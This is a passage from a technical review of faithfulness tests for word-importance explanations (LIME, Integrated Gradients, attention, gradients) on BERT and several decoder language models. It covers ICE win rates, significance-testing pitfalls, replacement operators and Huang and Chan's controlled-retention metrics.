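The normalisation doesn't affect the win rate, because it shifts and divides every score for a text by the same numbers. The one exception is when the classifier is more confident about the empty input than about the text. The denominator is then negative, which reverses the order of the sets unless the software handles such texts separately.

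ICE's word-level results measure sufficiency only. An explanation can win against random sets even if deleting its top words would leave the prediction intact.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients on BERT

The most relevant results for the three methods are in an appendix, which covers BERT-base on five data sets of 500 texts each, except e-SNLI, which has 417. The study labels the scores as sufficiency. They are presumably normalised scores for which higher is better, the reverse of ERASER's convention, because the highest-scoring methods are also the ones that significantly beat random sets of words.

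| Data set | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.617 | 0.492 | 0.398 | 0.394 |
| IMDB | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.385 | 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.450 | 0.406 | 0.352 | 0.383 |
| BoolQ | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| MultiRC | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.079 |

On SST-2, LIME is well ahead and is the only method that significantly beats random sets, which it does in 11.4% of texts. On IMDB's longer reviews, the plain gradient significantly beats random sets in 57.4% of texts and attention in 33.2%, while LIME and Integrated Gradients do so in 0%. No method significantly beats random sets in any text from the other three data sets.

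LIME scores higher than Integrated Gradients on SST-2, IMDB and e-SNLI, and slightly lower on BoolQ and MultiRC, where every method's score is close to zero. The order on IMDB is more surprising because it conflicts with ERASER's sufficiency scores for film reviews, though it is closer to the result of Atanasova and colleagues.

LIME may have used too few altered copies for such long texts, but the results table doesn't list how many it used. A shortage of copies can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Integrated Gradients uses none and did even worse.

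The choice of a 20% cut also affects the comparison. The study includes a second score, labelled as an area under the curve, which presumably combines several cuts. On IMDB, attention scores 0.346, gradients 0.345, Integrated Gradients 0.326 and LIME 0.284. Integrated Gradients is close to the leaders and ahead of LIME on this score, although it came last at the 20% cut. On SST-2, LIME leads on both scores.

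These results do not cover attention rollout, because the attention scores in ICE are plain averages of the attention weights across all layers and heads.

### Why a faithful explanation can fail the significance test

Because of how the test is designed, a significance rate of 0% is not reliable evidence that Integrated Gradients does no better than chance on SST-2.

Suppose a classifier bases its prediction entirely on "gorgeous", and the explanation ranks "gorgeous" first. A random fifth of the tokens also includes "gorgeous" about 20% of the time, and then it preserves the prediction too. Unless the explanation's other words raise its score further, its p-value will be as high as 0.2, even though its top word is correct. In the five-word film sentence, keeping 20% of the tokens leaves one word, and a random draw picks that same word a fifth of the time.

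SST texts average 18 words, according to Zhao and Aletras, so the 20% cut keeps about four. At that size, a prediction that depends on one or two strong words will rarely yield a significant result. A long review usually contains many weaker clues, and a random fifth of its words will include only about a fifth of them. An explanation that includes most of the clues can beat every random set, which may be why the only high significance rates come from IMDB. Keeping 5% of a long text would be a harder test, because random sets would seldom include any particular word.

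A correction for multiple testing makes small rates disappear altogether. When the researchers test many texts at once, they apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, in this case to 10%. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and accepts the first $k$ of them if the $k$-th is no larger than

$$0.10 \times \frac{k}{\text{number of texts}}$$

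With 100 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101 if the explanation counts as one of the sets. For 500 texts, the procedure accepts either no results or at least 50. A method that beat all 100 random sets on 49 texts but lost to most of them on the other texts would get a rate of 0%. With 50 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, and the procedure accepts either no results or at least 99.

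The rates for BERT fit this account, since each is either zero or above 10%. LIME's 11.4% on SST-2 is 57 texts, not far above the 50 required, so the contrast with 0% for Integrated Gradients may exaggerate a moderate difference. The 57.4% for gradients on IMDB is much stronger evidence, because chance can't explain that many significant texts.

### Seven language models

The main experiments cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. These models classify a text by continuing a prompt. The researchers explained their predictions with attention and gradients on SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News. They left out Integrated Gradients for models with 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory.

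The study covers 56 settings, combining seven models, four data sets and two explanation methods. When the researchers deleted the unselected words, 18 settings had a win rate below 50%, so the explanation typically did worse than random words. Four of these settings used attention and 14 used gradients, which is half of all the gradient settings.

The study calls these settings "anti-faithful". In several SST-2 texts, the gradient scores for Llama 3.1 selected the opening "a" but not the adjectives. For one text containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", every random set of words preserved the prediction better than the words in the explanation.

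Other cases among the 18 are probably noise. Attention had a win rate of 49.4% for DeepSeek on AG News and 47.5% for Llama 3.1 on the same data set. Elsewhere in the study, the confidence interval for a win rate of 34.2% runs from 28.7% to 39.7%. An interval that wide around 47.5% or 49.4% would include 50%, so neither result shows that the explanation was worse than random.

A few of the models were also poor classifiers. With the standard prompts, GPT-2 was right on 52% of SST-2 texts and 31% of e-SNLI pairs, no better than guessing between two categories and among three. An explanation can be faithful to a classifier that guesses, but when the text hardly affects the prediction, no explanation method can find words that affect it much.

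Changing only the wording of the prompt lowered attention's win rate with GPT-2 on SST-2 from 72.7% to 43.4%. The prompt affects how the classifier behaves, so a win rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

The researchers also compared win rates with human rationales on e-SNLI. For three models, an explanation's overlap with the human-marked words was almost uncorrelated with its score against random sets (correlations from −0.02 to 0.03). This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that plausibility can't substitute for faithfulness, at least for attention and gradients on this task.

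### How much the replacement operator matters

ICE's second operator, called retrieval infill, puts other words in the gaps instead of closing them. The fragment then has the length of a normal text. The win rates for attention show how much this changes the results:

| Model | e-SNLI, deletion | e-SNLI, infill | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, infill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% | 38.3% |
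| Llama 3.2 | 86.4% | 42.6% | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2% | 74.0% | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3% | 77.5% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral | 71.1% | 67.5% | 83.8% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek | 63.7% | 65.5% | 84.6% | 80.5% |
| LFM2 | 66.6% | 65.5% | 50.3% | 49.4% |

Llama 3.2's win rate changes the most, falling from 86.4% to 42.6% on e-SNLI when the operator is switched to infill. Attention looks clearly better than random words under the first operator but worse under infill. On IMDB, the same model's win rate rises under infill, so infill isn't simply a stricter test.

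This case is exceptional, though. Across all 28 combinations of model and data set, the median gap between the operators is about 3 percentage points, and only four gaps exceed 10. Most conclusions about attention would be the same with either operator, but an experimenter who used only one couldn't tell which conclusions would change.

The study reports that changing the operator moves the win rate across the threshold for positive evidence in 5 of the 28 comparisons, or 18%. That count depends on the threshold used, and the published win rates give three crossings at 50%, five at 55% and six at 60%. One of the three crossings at 50% is LFM2's change from 50.3% to 49.4% on IMDB, which is too small to mean anything.

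With infill at a 20% cut, words from elsewhere make up four fifths of the text, and some of them carry evidence about the category. If "terrible" is inserted next to "gorgeous", the prediction may change even though the explanation correctly selected "gorgeous". The researchers acknowledge that such words may cause the test to underestimate faithfulness.

Masking was worse still for GPT-2. On 100 SST-2 texts, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion but only 12.9% with an "unknown" token and 13.4% with padding. The researchers conclude that masking makes left-to-right models produce degenerate outputs. But damage that affected the explanation and the random sets equally should push the win rate towards 50%, not 13%. The win rate would fall this way if many masked texts produced identical outputs and the software counted ties as losses.

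Other experiments have found less dependence on the operator. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared blocking attention to unimportant tokens against replacing them with random ones. Random tokens made the explanations look slightly less faithful on GPT-2, and the difference was small on Mistral 7B. On both models, the explanation methods ranked in the same order with either operator. In the breast-scan study by Poolpol and colleagues, the same two methods did best on deletion with every operator, but which of the two came first depended on the operator.

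The share of tokens kept can matter as much as the operator. For GPT-2 on German reviews, gradients had a higher win rate than attention at a 10% cut (54.5% to 47.2%), but attention led at 20% (52.7% to 46.2%) and at 50% (66.6% to 42.0%). This check's results don't always match the study's other figures. All its French win rates are above 47%, while the main multilingual results put GPT-2's attention on French at 15.8%, using deletion and apparently the same 20% cut. Until someone explains that discrepancy, the individual win rates for language models deserve less trust than the broad pattern.

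### Controlling how much of the text remains

ICE gives every explanation the same number of words, whereas the soft metrics of Zhao and Aletras use the explanation's scores to decide how much of the text to keep. In January 2026, Huang and Chan measured how badly the soft metrics' approach distorts results for left-to-right language models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

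The ICE study used a version of the soft metrics that keeps or blanks each token's whole embedding at random. A token's score is its probability of being kept in the sufficiency test and its probability of being removed in the comprehensiveness test, so the average score determines the expected share of tokens kept or removed. On IMDb reviews with Llama 3.1, the sufficiency test kept about 18 words for Integrated Gradients and 17 for last-layer attention, but 80 for random scores. Random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better, compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients and 0.052 for attention, plausibly because they left more of the review in place.

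Huang and Chan's correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average reaches a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 average 0.28. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.425. The ranking is unchanged, but the test keeps more of the text. Two methods with the same target keep the same expected number of tokens.

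The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance when high-scored tokens tend to stay, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when they tend to go, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

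$$\mathrm{Sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Huang and Chan computed both for targets from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws per target, and took the area under the resulting curve. Higher values are better in every column below.

| Model and data set | Integrated Gradients, suff. | Attention, suff. | Random, suff. | Integrated Gradients, compr. | Attention, compr. | Random, compr. |
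|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDb | 0.585 | 0.603 | 0.551 | 0.410 | 0.433 | 0.412 |
| Llama, SST-2 | 0.577 | 0.592 | 0.549 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.357 | 0.337 | 0.291 | 2.153 | 1.574 | 1.888 |
| Mistral, IMDb | 0.463 | 0.495 | 0.401 | 0.442 | 0.463 | 0.420 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 0.451 | 0.453 | 0.317 | 0.435 | 0.336 | 0.466 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.352 | 0.360 | 0.312 | 0.474 | 0.471 | 0.403 |

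When the amount of text is controlled for, Integrated Gradients and attention both beat random scores on sufficiency in all six rows, but each loses to random scores on comprehensiveness in three. Neither method is consistently better than the other. Huang and Chan didn't test LIME, and they didn't test rollout either, because their attention scores come from the last layer alone.

The BoolQ scores for Llama exceed 1, which means that removing some tokens changed the prediction more than blanking the entire input did. This suggests that the model reacts erratically to blanked embeddings. The BoolQ scores also dominate the averages. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, has the highest average comprehensiveness on Llama over five data sets, at 0.919. Without BoolQ, its average would be 0.55, slightly below last-layer attention at 0.57.

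Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests in steps of 5% of the tokens, measuring how often the predicted category changed. Attention beat random order in every comparison. Integrated Gradients beat random order in every insertion test, but its deletion score on IMDb was below random on both models. It scored 0.169 with Llama, where random order scored 0.177, and 0.173 with Mistral, where random order scored 0.189.

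The settings may be partly to blame. Huang and Chan used only 16 integration steps to save memory, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed. A completeness check would show whether 16 steps were enough for texts as long as IMDb reviews. The soft metrics also require scores between 0 and 1, so experimenters have to convert negative scores first, which can remove the distinction between words that support a prediction and words that oppose it.
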